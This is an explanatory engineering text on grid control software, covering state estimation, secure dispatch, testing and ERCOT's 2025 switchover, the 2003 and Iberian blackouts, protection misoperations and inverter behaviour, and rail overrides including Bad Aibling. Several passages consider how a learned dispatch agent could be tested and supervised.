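Suppose a city needs 300 MW. A remote plant sells power at $20 per megawatt-hour. Two identical lines connect it to the city, and each can carry 200 MW. A plant inside the city charges $50 per megawatt-hour.

The cycle begins with measurements. The remote plant's meter shows an output of 200 MW, while the meters on the two lines show 103 and 99 MW, which add up to 202. The state estimator settles the disagreement with a model of the network, in which identical lines carry equal power. It looks for the flow x on each line that makes the sum of the squared differences between model and meters as small as possible:

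(x − 103)² + (x − 99)² + (2x − 200)²

The best fit is about 100.3 MW per line. Every meter reads within 2.7 MW of its fitted value, so the measurements and the model agree fairly well. Real estimators fit thousands of values at once and give more weight to the more accurate meters.

Now suppose the second line has tripped, but the model still has it in service. The meters read 200 MW at the plant, 200 MW on the first line and zero on the second. The best fit is 100 MW on each line, which differs from both line readings by 100 MW. A mismatch this large is a clear sign that the model or a meter is wrong.

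Contingency analysis then calculates the flow on each surviving line if another line fails:

flow after = flow before + d × flow on the lost line

Here d is the share of the lost line's power that moves to the surviving line. With only two lines, d is 1. If the remote plant sends 200 MW, each line carries 100 MW, and losing one puts 200 MW on the other, which is its limit. The remote plant can therefore securely send at most 200 MW, half of what the two lines could carry together.

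The dispatch program finds the cheapest outputs within that limit. If r and l are the outputs of the remote and local plants in MW, it minimises the hourly cost, 20r + 50l, subject to r + l = 300 and r ≤ 200. The remote plant therefore supplies 200 MW and the local one 100 MW, at $9,000 an hour. Without the N-1 rule, a remote plant big enough to supply the whole city would do so for $6,000 an hour, so security costs $3,000 an hour. The program sends each plant its target and repeats the cycle every few minutes, with automatic generation control making small corrections in between.

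### What a wrong line rating does

Suppose somebody enters each line's rating as 260 MW instead of 200 MW. The program then schedules 260 MW from the remote plant and 40 MW from the local one, at $7,200 an hour. It has solved the problem correctly using the wrong ratings. Each line carries 130 MW, well below its 200 MW limit, so nothing looks unusual. But if one line trips, the other has to carry 260 MW, 30% above its real limit. If that line trips too, the city has only the local plant's 40 MW.

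The state estimator cannot detect this mistake because it does not use line ratings. Contingency analysis does use them, but it reads the same wrong rating and reports that the grid is secure. A mathematical proof that the program finds the cheapest secure dispatch would still hold. The operators would notice only a saving of $1,800 an hour.

Real ratings are easy to get wrong because they depend on the weather. A line sags as it heats up, and wind cools it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reports that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, assumed an air temperature of 32°C and a wind of 1.9 metres per second when it calculated summer emergency ratings for many of its lines. On the afternoon of the blackout, the temperature was close to that, but the wind in parts of the Akron area was no more than 0.6 metres per second, so lines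 there could safely carry less than their ratings.

### Factory tests, site tests and parallel running

A grid operator usually buys its control software from a supplier and tests it in stages. In a factory acceptance test, the operator's staff go to the supplier's premises and work through a list of cases agreed in the contract. After installation, a site acceptance test repeats many of those cases with the operator's own network model, communication links and live measurements. This second test would probably reveal a power line whose status never reaches the new state estimator.

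During parallel running, the new system receives the same live data as the old one but controls nothing, and engineers investigate any differences in the results. This method is good at finding faults in the new program but poor at finding faults in data that both programs share. If both systems read the same incorrect 260 MW rating, for example, comparing their results would not reveal the error.

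Operators also practise on a training simulator, a copy of the control-room software connected to a simulated grid. It can reproduce a storm or a blackout at any time, which live testing cannot. But if the simulator takes its line ratings from the same database, the simulated line will carry 260 MW without trouble, and trainees will wrongly conclude that the dispatch is safe.

Some markets also commission outside audits against the market rules, like those in Western Australia.

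Operators may still not use a tool that passes these tests. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) draws on decades of control-room experience to list what staff expect from a tool. They want it to address a real problem, give accurate and unambiguous answers, and present them clearly. Someone must be able to keep it available around the clock, and operators must be able to take manual control if it malfunctions.

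### How Texas replaced its dispatch software

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid and wholesale market in most of the state, replaced its dispatch software in December 2025. The new program sets power plants' output and reserves together every five minutes, and treats each battery as a single device. ERCOT expects it to save more than a billion dollars a year.

Mereness (2025) describes the trials in *Real-Time Co-optimization Update*, a presentation to ERCOT's board. They began on 5 May 2025 with the companies that schedule power plants and batteries in the market.

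| Trial | What happened |
|---|---|
| Submissions | Companies sent plans and offers in the new format |
| Data points | Companies added and checked the new measurements |
| Open loop | The new program calculated dispatch that nobody had to follow |
| Set points | Companies followed the new instructions one at a time |
| Closed loop | Every company followed the new program for a few hours |
| Day-ahead market | ERCOT ran the next day's market at least twice without binding results |

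Each trial had exit criteria and a scorecard for every company. ERCOT (2024) set a goal of 98% succeeding in its plan for testing whether companies could send data and follow instructions. The rest needed a plan for catching up in the next trial.

The closed-loop trials tested how the grid responds when plants follow the new program's instructions, which parallel running cannot test. ERCOT held the first on 11 September 2025, after the earlier trials had met their criteria. It scheduled another for 30 October to observe changes in the tuning of frequency control and to retest functions before the switch (ERCOT, 2025).

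ERCOT's *Live production two-hour test for RTC+B closed-loop frequency control* (2025) gives the rules for the October test. By 3 p.m. the day before, companies had to load the new system with the same energy prices and quantities they were using in the real market. ERCOT planned to contact them about problems at 4 p.m. and 7 p.m. On the day of the test, everyone joined a conference call at 7 a.m., two hours before work began on moving control to the new system and back. The new system would send dispatch instructions every five minutes and frequency corrections every four seconds. A company whose plant could not comply could ask for an exception in advance. ERCOT also warned that its public dashboards would be wrong during the test because they would still show data from the old system.

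The test ran from 10:35 a.m. to 12:35 p.m. Mereness reports that frequency control had improved and that no new problems appeared. The final switch came at midnight on 4 December. Moving the data links of 95 companies took less than five minutes, and moving their market submissions took almost two hours. ERCOT had prepared for this delay by having companies submit to both systems.

The new system worked well in its first 48 hours. Two generating units failed, and ERCOT restored the frequency within 15 minutes. On the second afternoon, wind and solar output fell below the forecast, and ERCOT called up 1,415 MW of reserve plant for an hour and a half. But the trials had not found every problem. Automatic price checks revealed a possible error of about $1 per megawatt-hour in the first day-ahead market, which ERCOT traced to a defect and fixed the next day. ERCOT had also identified five breaches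 of its own market rules to report to the state regulator, and it planned several more software releases for early 2026.

The final step before the switch was to confirm that ERCOT and the market were ready. Texas RE, the regional reliability monitor, received regular updates and supported work to reduce the risks. A railway's independent assessor, by contrast, would have had to judge the evidence for the software itself.

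### Certified operators and control centres

NERC certifies organisations before they take on certain roles, such as operating a transmission network or overseeing reliability across a region. A review team examines the control centre, including its procedures, staff and tools. NERC may review the certificate if the organisation replaces its energy management system. The reviewers would ask whether the organisation can still do its job with the new system, which is a different question from whether the program is correct.

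Under the standard PER-003, anyone who performs reliability tasks in real time must pass an examination for a NERC certificate in their role and keep the certificate valid. A second standard, PER-005, covers training. As Cassiadoro and colleagues explain, each organisation must list the real-time tasks on which its part of the grid depends and verify that its staff can perform them. Operators must be ready even for tasks so rare that they may never face them in their careers.

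A certificate covers the operator's skill, but its value during an emergency depends on what the operator can see. In August 2003, some operators in Ohio did not know that they could see very little of what was happening on the grid.

### The blackout of August 2003

The blackout on 14 August 2003 affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Control room problems began almost four hours earlier at the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw reliability for FirstEnergy and other utilities.

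At about 12:15 p.m., MISO's state estimator produced a result with a large mismatch because a line in Indiana was out of service and its status had not reached the model automatically. While looking for the cause, an analyst switched off the timer that ran the estimator every five minutes. He corrected the line's status and had a good result by 1 p.m., but he forgot to switch the timer back on and went to lunch.

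Colleagues noticed at about 2:40 p.m., but the estimator failed again when they restarted it because the model still showed another line in service that had tripped at 2:02 p.m. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the loss of this line had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area. It mattered to the blackout only because it stopped MISO's software from working. An operator mistakenly told the engineer that the line was in service, which delayed the fix by about another 20 minutes. MISO's tools returned to normal at 4:04 p.m., about two minutes before the failures began to cascade.

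Unlike the estimator, FirstEnergy's alarm software gave no warning when it stalled shortly after 2:14 p.m. Operators rely on alarms because nobody can watch thousands of measurements at once, so without any alarms, the grid appeared to be running normally. The rest of the system kept collecting correct data, and an operator who knew about the failure could have checked the displays by hand.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 2:41 p.m., the stalled alarm program transferred automatically to the backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Some screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds now took up to 59 seconds. Paper charts in the control room kept scrolling, but their pens drew straight lines at the last recorded value. The failures automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the main server at 3:08 p.m. Its diagnostics showed every program running, although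 the alarms were still frozen. The staff did not check with the control room, and nobody there mentioned the alarms to them until 3:42 p.m.

Between 3:05 and 3:42 p.m., FirstEnergy lost three major lines. They were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, and each touched a tree that the company had allowed to grow too tall. Even a correctly calculated rating would have been misleading, because it assumes clear space under the line. After the first failure, the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but FirstEnergy did not know this, partly because it did not routinely run contingency analysis.

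Calls from outside the control room gave FirstEnergy's operators independent evidence that their tools had failed, but the operators trusted their screens more. The neighbouring utility AEP called at 2:32 p.m. to report that a line had tripped and come back. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. MISO, another regional operator and FirstEnergy's own field staff also called with information that conflicted with what the operators saw on their screens.

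NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause and blamed the decisions of the people and organisations involved. This supports the grid's practice of certifying organisations, since a better-run company would have trimmed its trees and told its operators about the server failures. But the alarm software also lacked a safeguard. The Task Force points out that such a system can be set up to warn operators when it fails, and FirstEnergy's was not.

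The Task Force's first recommendation was to make compliance with reliability rules mandatory, with substantial penalties. It also recommended better training and certification for operators, according to ACHR News' *Task Force Issues Final Report on 2003 Blackout* (2004). Congress provided for mandatory standards in 2005, and the first ones became enforceable in the United States in 2007.

Two later standards deal directly with what went wrong in the control rooms. TOP-010 applies to transmission operators and to the organisations that balance generation with demand, and IRO-018 applies to regional reliability coordinators such as MISO. Both require procedures for judging the quality of real-time data, showing that quality to operators and fixing problems. Transmission operators and reliability coordinators must have similar procedures for the quality of their analysis, including state estimation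 results. All of these organisations must also have a monitor that alerts operators when the alarm software fails. According to NERC's explanatory notes, the monitor must not fail when the alarm software does.

### How often control rooms lose their tools

Control rooms still regularly lose parts of their energy management systems, though the consequences are usually mild. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) counts 42 such events in 2024, up from 33 the year before, although the five-year trend was still downward. In 27 of the 42, operators completely lost the ability to monitor or control their part of the grid. None led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customers' supply.

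From 2020 to 2024, the average system outage lasted 77 minutes, and the systems were available 99.992% of the time, which means about 42 minutes of downtime a year. Software problems, including program bugs, modelling errors and corrupted databases, were the most common cause, followed by communication and maintenance problems. In one case a control centre lost contact with its system because the licence for a network connection had expired. In another, staff replaced a failed satellite clock and set up the time signal incorrectly, which cut off all monitoring and control.

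Ten of the events in 2024 involved the loss of state estimation or contingency analysis, compared with six in 2023. NERC mostly blames operators' models of neighbouring networks. Operators have extended their models further beyond their own borders, so they have to rely on other companies to report every new substation. MISO had a similar problem in 2003.

Texas also publishes a continuous measure of quality. Texas RE reports that ERCOT's state estimator found a solution more than 99.98% of the time in 2025, against a goal of 97%. The goal allows about 43 minutes a day without a solution, and the estimator averaged at most about 17 seconds. It did this even though the measurements most critical to it were available only 92.4% of the time.

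These figures include tools that stopped working or failed to find a solution, but not tools that ran on time and gave a wrong answer. In the two-line example, the grid would be insecure all year even though the state estimator found a solution every time and the dispatch program was always available.

### Testing a learned dispatch agent

ERCOT's sequence of trials would suit a learned agent well because none of the steps requires anyone to read the agent's rules. Engineers could first run the agent in open loop beside the conventional program, then let a few plants follow it, and then give it control for two hours with the old system ready to take over.

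Dispatch also offers an unusually good standard of comparison, because the conventional program calculates the cheapest secure answer. If the agent proposes 195 MW from the remote plant and 105 MW from the local one, the result is secure but costs $9,150 an hour, $150 more than necessary. If it proposes 205 and 95 MW, the cost falls to $8,850, but the loss of one line would overload the other. Any proposal that meets the demand for less than the cheapest secure cost must break a limit. Engineers should therefore treat a cost below that optimum as a warning, and score security separately from cost.

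The comparison works only if the conventional program has the right data. A wrong rating could also be harder to correct in an agent than in the conventional program, where engineers can change the number in the database and the next cycle will use it. An agent trained on lines rated at 260 MW may have learned that limit. Engineers would then have to retrain the agent and repeat the trials, unless the rating is one of its inputs and the agent has learned to respond when the rating changes.

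A larger weakness is that parallel running mostly samples ordinary days. Texas RE lists two severe weather events for the Texas grid in 2025, winter storms in January and February. ERCOT's trials began in May, so they included neither. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026) describes almost entirely smooth conditions after the switch until Winter Storm Fern arrived in January 2026. Both live tests also ran around midday, but evenings are harder because solar output in Texas can fall by more than 15,000 MW in an hour.

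Operators had good reason to avoid those hours, since a failed test would have done the most harm then. Some of this caution is justified for conventional dispatch software, because it solves the same written equations at noon and in a storm. The equations may contain bad data, but engineers can check which limits they enforce. A learned agent gives no such assurance, because its good performance at noon could depend on patterns that disappear in the evening. Its live tests would have to move gradually into harder hours and seasons, and even then they would be brief. By the formula for failure-free testing, four hours of live control without a failure support only the claim that the agent fails less than once every 80 minutes. A month of parallel running without a failure supports the claim that it fails less than once every ten days.

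Quality checks would have to continue after the agent entered service, and measure more than whether it was running. The monitor that TOP-010 requires would catch an agent that stalled, as FirstEnergy's alarms did. But a learned agent is more likely to issue wrong but plausible instructions on time, and it has no built-in equivalent of the state estimator's mismatch. A separate program could supply one by running contingency analysis on each proposal. It would need to get line ratings and switch positions from a different source than the agent, because with the same data it would repeat the agent's mistakes.

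Operators would also need to know in advance what to do when the two disagree. FirstEnergy's staff received several correct warnings by telephone but had no rule for when to believe a caller over their own screens. For a learned agent, the rule could be to return to the conventional program first and investigate afterwards. That requires keeping the conventional program running with current data as long as the agent is in service, as ERCOT did during its two-hour tests, and keeping operators who know how to use it.

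## Automatic grid actions that no operator approves

A short circuit on a power line can destabilise a grid in less than a second, whereas switching back to a conventional dispatch program takes minutes. Grid companies therefore leave the fastest decisions to automatic equipment. Nobody can approve each action as it happens, so engineers have to approve the equipment's rules in advance. They can read the rules of relays and remedial action schemes, but mostly not those of the inverters that connect solar plants and batteries to the grid. The industry therefore has years of experience with opaque control.

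### Too fast for an operator

In May 2021 a transformer at a gas-fired power plant near Odessa, Texas, short-circuited. According to NERC and Texas RE's *Odessa Disturbance* (2021), automatic equipment disconnected it within a twentieth of a second (three cycles of the alternating current).

A sudden loss of generation leaves only slightly more time. Suppose a 60 Hz grid loses a tenth of its generation, and its spinning machines store as much energy as customers use in four seconds. That stored energy covers the shortfall at first, so the machines slow down and the frequency starts to fall at

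60 × 0.1 / (2 × 4) = 0.75 Hz per second

The factor of 2 comes from the stored energy's dependence on the square of the speed. If nothing else responds, the frequency passes 59.3 Hz in just under a second, before an operator could finish reading the first alarm.

### Relays, load shedding and remedial action schemes

A common type of protection relay divides the voltage on a line by the current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so the ratio drops sharply. Suppose engineers set a relay to open the line's circuit breakers when the ratio falls below 50 ohms. In normal service the line might run at 200,000 volts and 1,000 amps, which gives 200 ohms. A short circuit might give 100,000 volts and 5,000 amps, or 20 ohms, so the relay would open the breakers.

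If the relay fails to trip during a fault, backup relays have to disconnect a larger area. The relay can also trip when there is no fault. On a badly stressed grid, the same line might carry 3,500 amps at 170,000 volts, an impedance of 49 ohms, and the relay would disconnect a healthy line when it is most needed. A relay disconnected Ohio's Sammis–Star line in roughly this way on 14 August 2003, which set off the uncontrolled part of the blackout.

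Under-frequency load shedding disconnects blocks of customers as grid frequency falls below set levels. A utility might drop 5% of demand at 59.3 Hz and further blocks at lower frequencies, until demand matches the remaining generation. If the blocks are too small, the frequency keeps falling. Rooftop solar panels complicate the choice of blocks, because disconnecting a neighbourhood that produces more than it uses makes the shortage worse.

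Each remedial action scheme responds to a particular condition on a particular grid. In the dispatch example, the city needs 300 MW and has two 200 MW lines to a cheap remote plant, which N-1 security limits to 200 MW. Engineers could install a scheme that, when one line trips, immediately disconnects a 100 MW generator at the plant and 100 MW of factories in the city. With the scheme in place, the plant could supply all 300 MW while both lines are working, saving $3,000 an hour.

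If the scheme does nothing when a line trips, the other line must carry 300 MW, 50% above its limit. If it acts while both lines are healthy, it cuts off the factories unnecessarily. The scheme can also become outdated. If the city grows and the remote plant sends 350 MW, the scheme still disconnects only 100 MW, and the other line must carry 250 MW, 50 MW above its limit.

### How a remedial action scheme gets approved

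The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States. According to Henneberg and Erwin's *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes*, FERC called three early standards for remedial action schemes "fill in the blank" and ruled them unenforceable. It also objected that they gave duties to the wrong regional bodies. FERC's *Remedial Action Schemes Reliability Standard* (2017) approved a replacement, PRC-012-2, which set up a continent-wide review programme.

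Before switching on a new or modified scheme, the owner must send its design to the regional reliability coordinator. The coordinator normally has four months to review it, and the owner must resolve any reliability problems before putting the scheme into service.

Engineers must consider what happens if part of the scheme breaks. Suppose the city's scheme receives its signal over a single communication link. If the link is down when a line trips, the surviving line overloads. NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2023) does not allow this. The grid must still meet its performance requirements if any one component fails when the scheme should act. It must also remain stable and within its limits if a faulty component makes the scheme act by mistake.

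These two requirements conflict. A second link that can trigger the scheme by itself protects against a missed signal but roughly doubles the chance of a false one. Engineers can use three links and require two to agree, as in an interlocking, but doing nothing is not a safe fallback on a grid.

The standard has looser rules for "limited impact" schemes, which cannot cause or contribute to cascading outages or instability, whether they act by mistake or fail to act. These schemes do not have to tolerate the failure of a single component.

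Checks continue after approval:

| When | What the standard requires |
|---|---|
| At least every five years | Planners evaluate whether the scheme still works on the current grid |
| At least every six years, or twelve for limited-impact schemes | The owner tests that the scheme functions |
| Within 120 days of the scheme acting, or failing to act | The owner analyses whether conditions justified the action, whether the scheme responded as designed, whether it solved the problem and whether it had side effects |

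NERC's *PRC-012-2* (2015), an early draft, justifies the evaluation every five years by noting that changes to the grid can make a scheme less effective, as in the example of the growing city. A functional test would not reveal this, because the scheme would still disconnect its 100 MW correctly.

### How often protection acts wrongly

A misoperation occurs when a protection system does not perform as intended. NERC calculates the misoperation rate by dividing misoperations by all protection operations, according to ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025). WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* lists 53 misoperations and 1,223 operations in western North America in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. The Midwest Reliability Organization's region had a rate of nearly 6% in 2024, its lowest in six years, and Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data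 Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* projected a similar rate for 2025.

Protection systems act wrongly about once in every 20 operations. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the most common kind of misoperation. This rate is not comparable with a railway's dangerous failures per hour, because it doesn't count the disturbances in which relays correctly did nothing. A grid that meets the N-1 rule can normally survive one unnecessary trip, but a misoperation can make another failure much worse.

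The percentages do not show why relays misoperate. A working group at NERC (2026) planned to publish its first annual analysis of the causes, written for protection engineers, by the end of 2026.

### Inverters as black boxes

Solar panels and batteries produce direct current, and inverters convert it to the alternating current that the grid uses. Most inverters measure the grid's voltage continuously and adjust their output to match within milliseconds. Their software also stops production or disconnects the inverter when necessary to protect the equipment.

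Manufacturers usually keep their inverters' control software secret. In a type test, a laboratory puts a sample inverter through a fixed set of voltages and frequencies, so the test provides little evidence of how the inverter behaves under other conditions. Manufacturers also supply simulation models, but often in a form that grid engineers can run without being able to read the code.

The Blue Cut wildfire in southern California exposed the weakness of this arrangement on 16 August 2016. The fire caused short circuits on transmission lines, and solar plants cut their output by about 1,200 MW. NERC's investigation traced about 700 MW of this to a measurement error. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, which led some inverters to calculate a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnect at once, although the real frequency had barely changed. About 450 MW more was lost because other inverters'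 software paused output whenever the voltage was too low.

### The Odessa disturbances

By 2021, NERC had published four reports on such events in California, two alerts to the industry, and two guidelines. The short circuit near Odessa on 9 May 2021 caused the first widespread event of this kind in Texas. The gas plant lost 192 MW. Wind farms lost 36 MW, and solar plants up to 200 miles away lost 1,112 MW, although the short circuit had not cut any of them off from the grid.

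| What the solar plants' controls did | Output lost (MW) |
|---|---|
| Disconnected because the timing of the voltage wave shifted suddenly | 389 |
| Disconnected inverters because of a brief overvoltage | 269 |
| Paused at low voltage, then recovered too slowly | 153 |
| Disconnected whole groups of inverters because of an overvoltage | 147 |
| Disconnected because of a low frequency reading | 69 |
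| Unknown or not analysed | 85 |

At one plant, the inverters caused the overvoltage that disconnected them. During the short circuit they injected reactive current, which raises the voltage without delivering energy. They kept injecting it after the voltage had recovered, which pushed the voltage at their terminals to more than 30% above normal. The manufacturer had set the software to disconnect the inverters at that level, and the plant's staff could not change the limit.

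NERC's standard for such protection settings, PRC-024, did not prevent this, and NERC and Texas RE expected that the newly updated version, PRC-024-3, would not either. That version set limits for voltage averaged over the wave at the point where the plant joins the grid, but the inverters reacted to peaks lasting a few milliseconds at their own terminals. Auditors also checked only documents showing the plant's settings, not whether the plant had stayed connected during real disturbances. Several owners told investigators that their plants had "operated as designed".

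Simulations did not show the problem because planners' usual models left out too much detail about how inverters protect themselves. NERC and Texas RE argue that more detailed simulations before connection should have revealed all the problems. That seems optimistic, since a simulation can reveal a hidden limit only if the manufacturer included it in the model.

Correcting one setting did not necessarily solve the problem. One plant disconnected in the May event and again in a smaller one on 26 June, although it was updating its inverters between the two. The shift in the voltage wave caused the first disconnection, and excessive current caused the second. Investigators struggled to find causes because only one plant had detailed recordings from inverters that had tripped.

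Most of the plants planned no changes. In 2022, another disturbance near Odessa cut solar output by 1,709 MW at 14 sites, according to ERCOT's *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022). Nine of these sites had also lost output in 2021, and the earlier NERC report had identified eight of them. The industry knew about the behaviour and the affected plants, but nobody had clear authority to make the owners correct it.

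Batteries use inverters too. After two disturbances in 2022, NERC found that battery plants had partly disconnected during ordinary short circuits, for some of the same reasons as solar plants and for some new ones.

### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost power. European law required an expert panel to investigate. The panel had 49 members and was led by experts from two grid operators that the blackout had not directly affected, according to *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators. The panel found no single cause and did not assign liability.

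ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) gives the sequence of automatic disconnections in Spain. Generators producing 355 MW disconnected in Granada at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW followed in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across five provinces a second later. Many of these generators had been absorbing reactive power, which holds the voltage down. When they disconnected, the voltage rose, and protection systems disconnected more generators.

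The panel found that many protection settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. pv magazine reports that a significant number of renewable plants disconnected before the voltage at their connection points reached the specified threshold. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, so the permitted voltage was already close to the level at which plants disconnect.

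Voltage control was weak even where generators stayed connected. Renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, so they did not absorb more when the voltage rose. Conventional generators had to follow their reactive-power target at least 75% of the time, but the rules did not specify how quickly they had to respond, so a generator could comply all year and still not help during the few seconds that mattered. Missing the target had no financial consequence. Some generators fell short, although the panel noted that they might have had exemptions.

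Automatic load shedding operated in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Engineers had designed it for a shortage of generation, but this collapse began with excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

### Comparing models with recorded events

American regulators have responded with performance rules. In July 2025 FERC approved PRC-029, which requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through a defined range of disturbances. A recording shows whether a plant stayed connected, so no one has to read the manufacturer's code to check compliance.

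In February 2026, FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) added stricter rules for simulation models. Under the new definitions, model verification means reviewing documents to confirm that the model matches the equipment's design and settings, while model validation means comparing the simulation with measurements. A model could pass verification but fail validation if, for example, the documents left out a fixed voltage limit.

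Engineers can validate a model of one plant by feeding the model the voltage recorded during a disturbance and comparing its predicted output with the recorded output. If the model predicts that a 100 MW plant will keep running, but the plant's recorded output drops to zero, the model is missing something. Under MOD-033-3, planners must compare their model of the whole grid with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 months, in steady operation and during a disturbance.

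A separate standard, MOD-026-2, requires plant owners to provide detailed models of their inverters. It exempts existing plants whose manufacturer no longer supports such models. Six grid operators, including ERCOT and MISO, objected that the exemption would prevent them from assessing parts of their grids accurately. NERC replied that owners could build their own models only through expensive tests that deliberately stress the equipment and could endanger the grid. It suggested using generic models with figures from similar plants. FERC accepted this and expected few plants to qualify for the exemption. But inverters with similar specifications can have different hidden limits, so generic models are least reliable for those limits, which is where the Odessa problems arose.

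Large computer facilities' use of power now raises related concerns. In May 2026, NERC planned to issue an alert with "Essential Actions" on how the industry models, records, commissions and protects these facilities, according to NERC's *Open Board of Trustees Mid Year Meeting Materials* (2026).

### From inverters to learned agents

A narrow trigger and a limited action would make even an opaque agent easier to approve. Suppose a learned agent could only decide when to disconnect the 100 MW generator and the factories in the city example. Engineers could study what happens if it acts by mistake or fails to act when it should, as PRC-012-2 requires for a conventional scheme. They would not need to know how the agent decides, as long as the grid could survive either mistake.

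Studying every possible mistake in advance stops working as the agent's choices multiply. An agent that may operate up to three of 200 circuit breakers at once has 1,333,500 possible actions. Engineers would have to study each one under many grid conditions, because a disconnection that is harmless at night could overload a line on a summer afternoon. The grid company could allow only actions that it has already studied, but the agent would then lose some of the flexibility that makes it attractive.

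A company can also check a learned agent as a black box against recorded events, provided that it records everything the agent received and keeps the exact version that was running. But the results would apply to fewer situations than they do for an inverter. An inverter disconnects because of a few measurements, and if a recording reveals a fixed voltage limit, that limit applies to every inverter with the same software. An agent's decision could depend on thousands of values, which will be different in the next storm. Retraining could also change how the agent responds to the recorded event.

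If neighbouring grid companies bought the same agent, one disturbance could make several copies act wrongly at the same time. In the 2021 Odessa disturbance, inverters from only three manufacturers accounted for the lost solar output, though the affected plants were spread across much of West Texas.

A misoperation is also hard to define for an agent with no written trigger. With a remedial action scheme, an engineer can check the recording to see whether a line tripped, and therefore whether the scheme should have acted. For a learned agent, engineers would have to simulate the alternatives and decide afterwards what it should have done. They might reasonably disagree, especially when the agent did nothing and the grid remained stable.

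## Overrides and degraded working

A relay that acts within milliseconds is too fast for anyone to overrule. Most other control software leaves people time to step in, and engineers provide overrides that let them set aside or replace the automation's actions. Some overrides work by removing a safeguard, while others leave every safeguard in place.

### Four kinds of override

An override can stop the automation, limit it, replace its output or set aside its protection. These are typical examples:

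| Effect | Example | Who uses it | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Rail: switch off automatic route setting | Signaller | Interlocking, train protection |
| Stop | Grid: switch off automatic generation control | Grid operator | Relays, load shedding |
| Limit | Rail: block a signal so that the program cannot set a route from it | Signaller | Interlocking, train protection |
| Limit | Grid: enter a lower limit for a line in the dispatch program | Grid operator | Contingency analysis, relays |
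| Replace | Rail: set a route by hand | Signaller | Interlocking, train protection |
| Replace | Grid: order a plant to produce a fixed amount (manual dispatch) | Grid operator | Contingency analysis, relays |
| Set aside protection | Rail: let a train pass the point where its permission to move ends | Driver, with the signaller's permission | A speed limit and the driver's eyesight |
| Set aside protection | Grid: disable a remedial action scheme | Grid operator | Relays, and lower limits on the lines |

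The city with two 200 MW lines to a cheap remote plant shows how limiting a program differs from replacing its output. Suppose the wind drops and an operator thinks each line can safely carry only 180 MW. The operator can enter the lower limit, and the program will then take 180 MW from the remote plant and 120 MW from the local one, at $9,600 an hour instead of $9,000. Or the operator can order the remote plant to produce 180 MW, which gives the same result for now. But if demand later falls to 150 MW, the program with the lower limit will reduce the remote plant's output, while the manual order will keep it producing 30 MW too much until somebody changes the order.

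The operator has to cut the remote plant's output to 200 MW before disabling the city's remedial action scheme, because the plant can securely supply all 300 MW only while the scheme is working.

Modern control systems normally log such commands with the time but not the reason. The reason is also worth recording, because operators who use manual dispatch more and more often may have stopped trusting the program, or may know something about the grid that the program's model leaves out.

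### The override in European train control

In the European Train Control System, a train's permission to run ends at a point called its end of authority. The on-board computer brakes a train that passes this point unless an override is active, as the European Railway Agency's *Degraded situations (DEG)* explains. Without an override, a fault that prevented the system from extending a train's permission would leave the train stuck.

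The European Railway Agency's *Authorising the passing of an EOA (OVR)*, from a handbook for drivers, sets out the procedure for passing an end of authority (EOA). The signaller gives the driver a formal instruction for that particular EOA. The driver checks the speed limit, presses the override button and drives past the point. The button works only if the train is moving slowly enough, the driver has entered valid train data, and the equipment is in a suitable mode. Each country sets its own speed limits for this procedure.

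The override ends automatically after a set time or distance, or as soon as the train has passed the point or received new permission. If it ends too early, the driver must activate it again. Afterwards the train may continue in a mode called "staff responsible", in which the driver must make sure the track is clear.

These conditions keep the override short and slow, but they do not include a check that the signaller has agreed. The handbook forbids drivers from using the button without the signaller's instruction, and the system relies on them to obey. A driver who misheard the signaller could still activate the override.

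### The Bad Aibling collision

On 9 February 2016, two passenger trains collided head-on between Bad Aibling and Kolbermoor, on a single-track line in Bavaria. Eleven people died that day and a twelfth two months later. Germany's rail accident investigation agency, the Bundesstelle für Eisenbahnunfalluntersuchung, found that the signalling had worked properly (*Untersuchungsbericht Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling*, 2018). The signaller had bypassed it with a substitute signal, an extra light that lets a train pass a main signal showing stop.

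The timetable had the trains passing each other at Kolbermoor, where the line has two tracks. The eastbound train was running about five minutes late.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6:29 | The signaller accepts the westbound train and very probably sets its route through Kolbermoor straight away |
| 6:40 | The westbound train arrives at Kolbermoor |
| 6:42 | The eastbound train arrives at Bad Aibling |
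| 6:43 | The eastbound train leaves Bad Aibling on a substitute signal |
| 6:45 | The westbound train leaves Kolbermoor on a clear signal |
| 6:45 | The eastbound train leaves an intermediate stop and passes a stop signal on another substitute signal |
| 6:46 | The trains collide |

The signaller had apparently forgotten the westbound route. When he tried to clear the signal for the eastbound train, the interlocking would not allow it, because it had already reserved the track for the westbound train. He took this for a fault. The control panel did not show why a signal could not be cleared, so he had to work out the reason from lights scattered across the panel.

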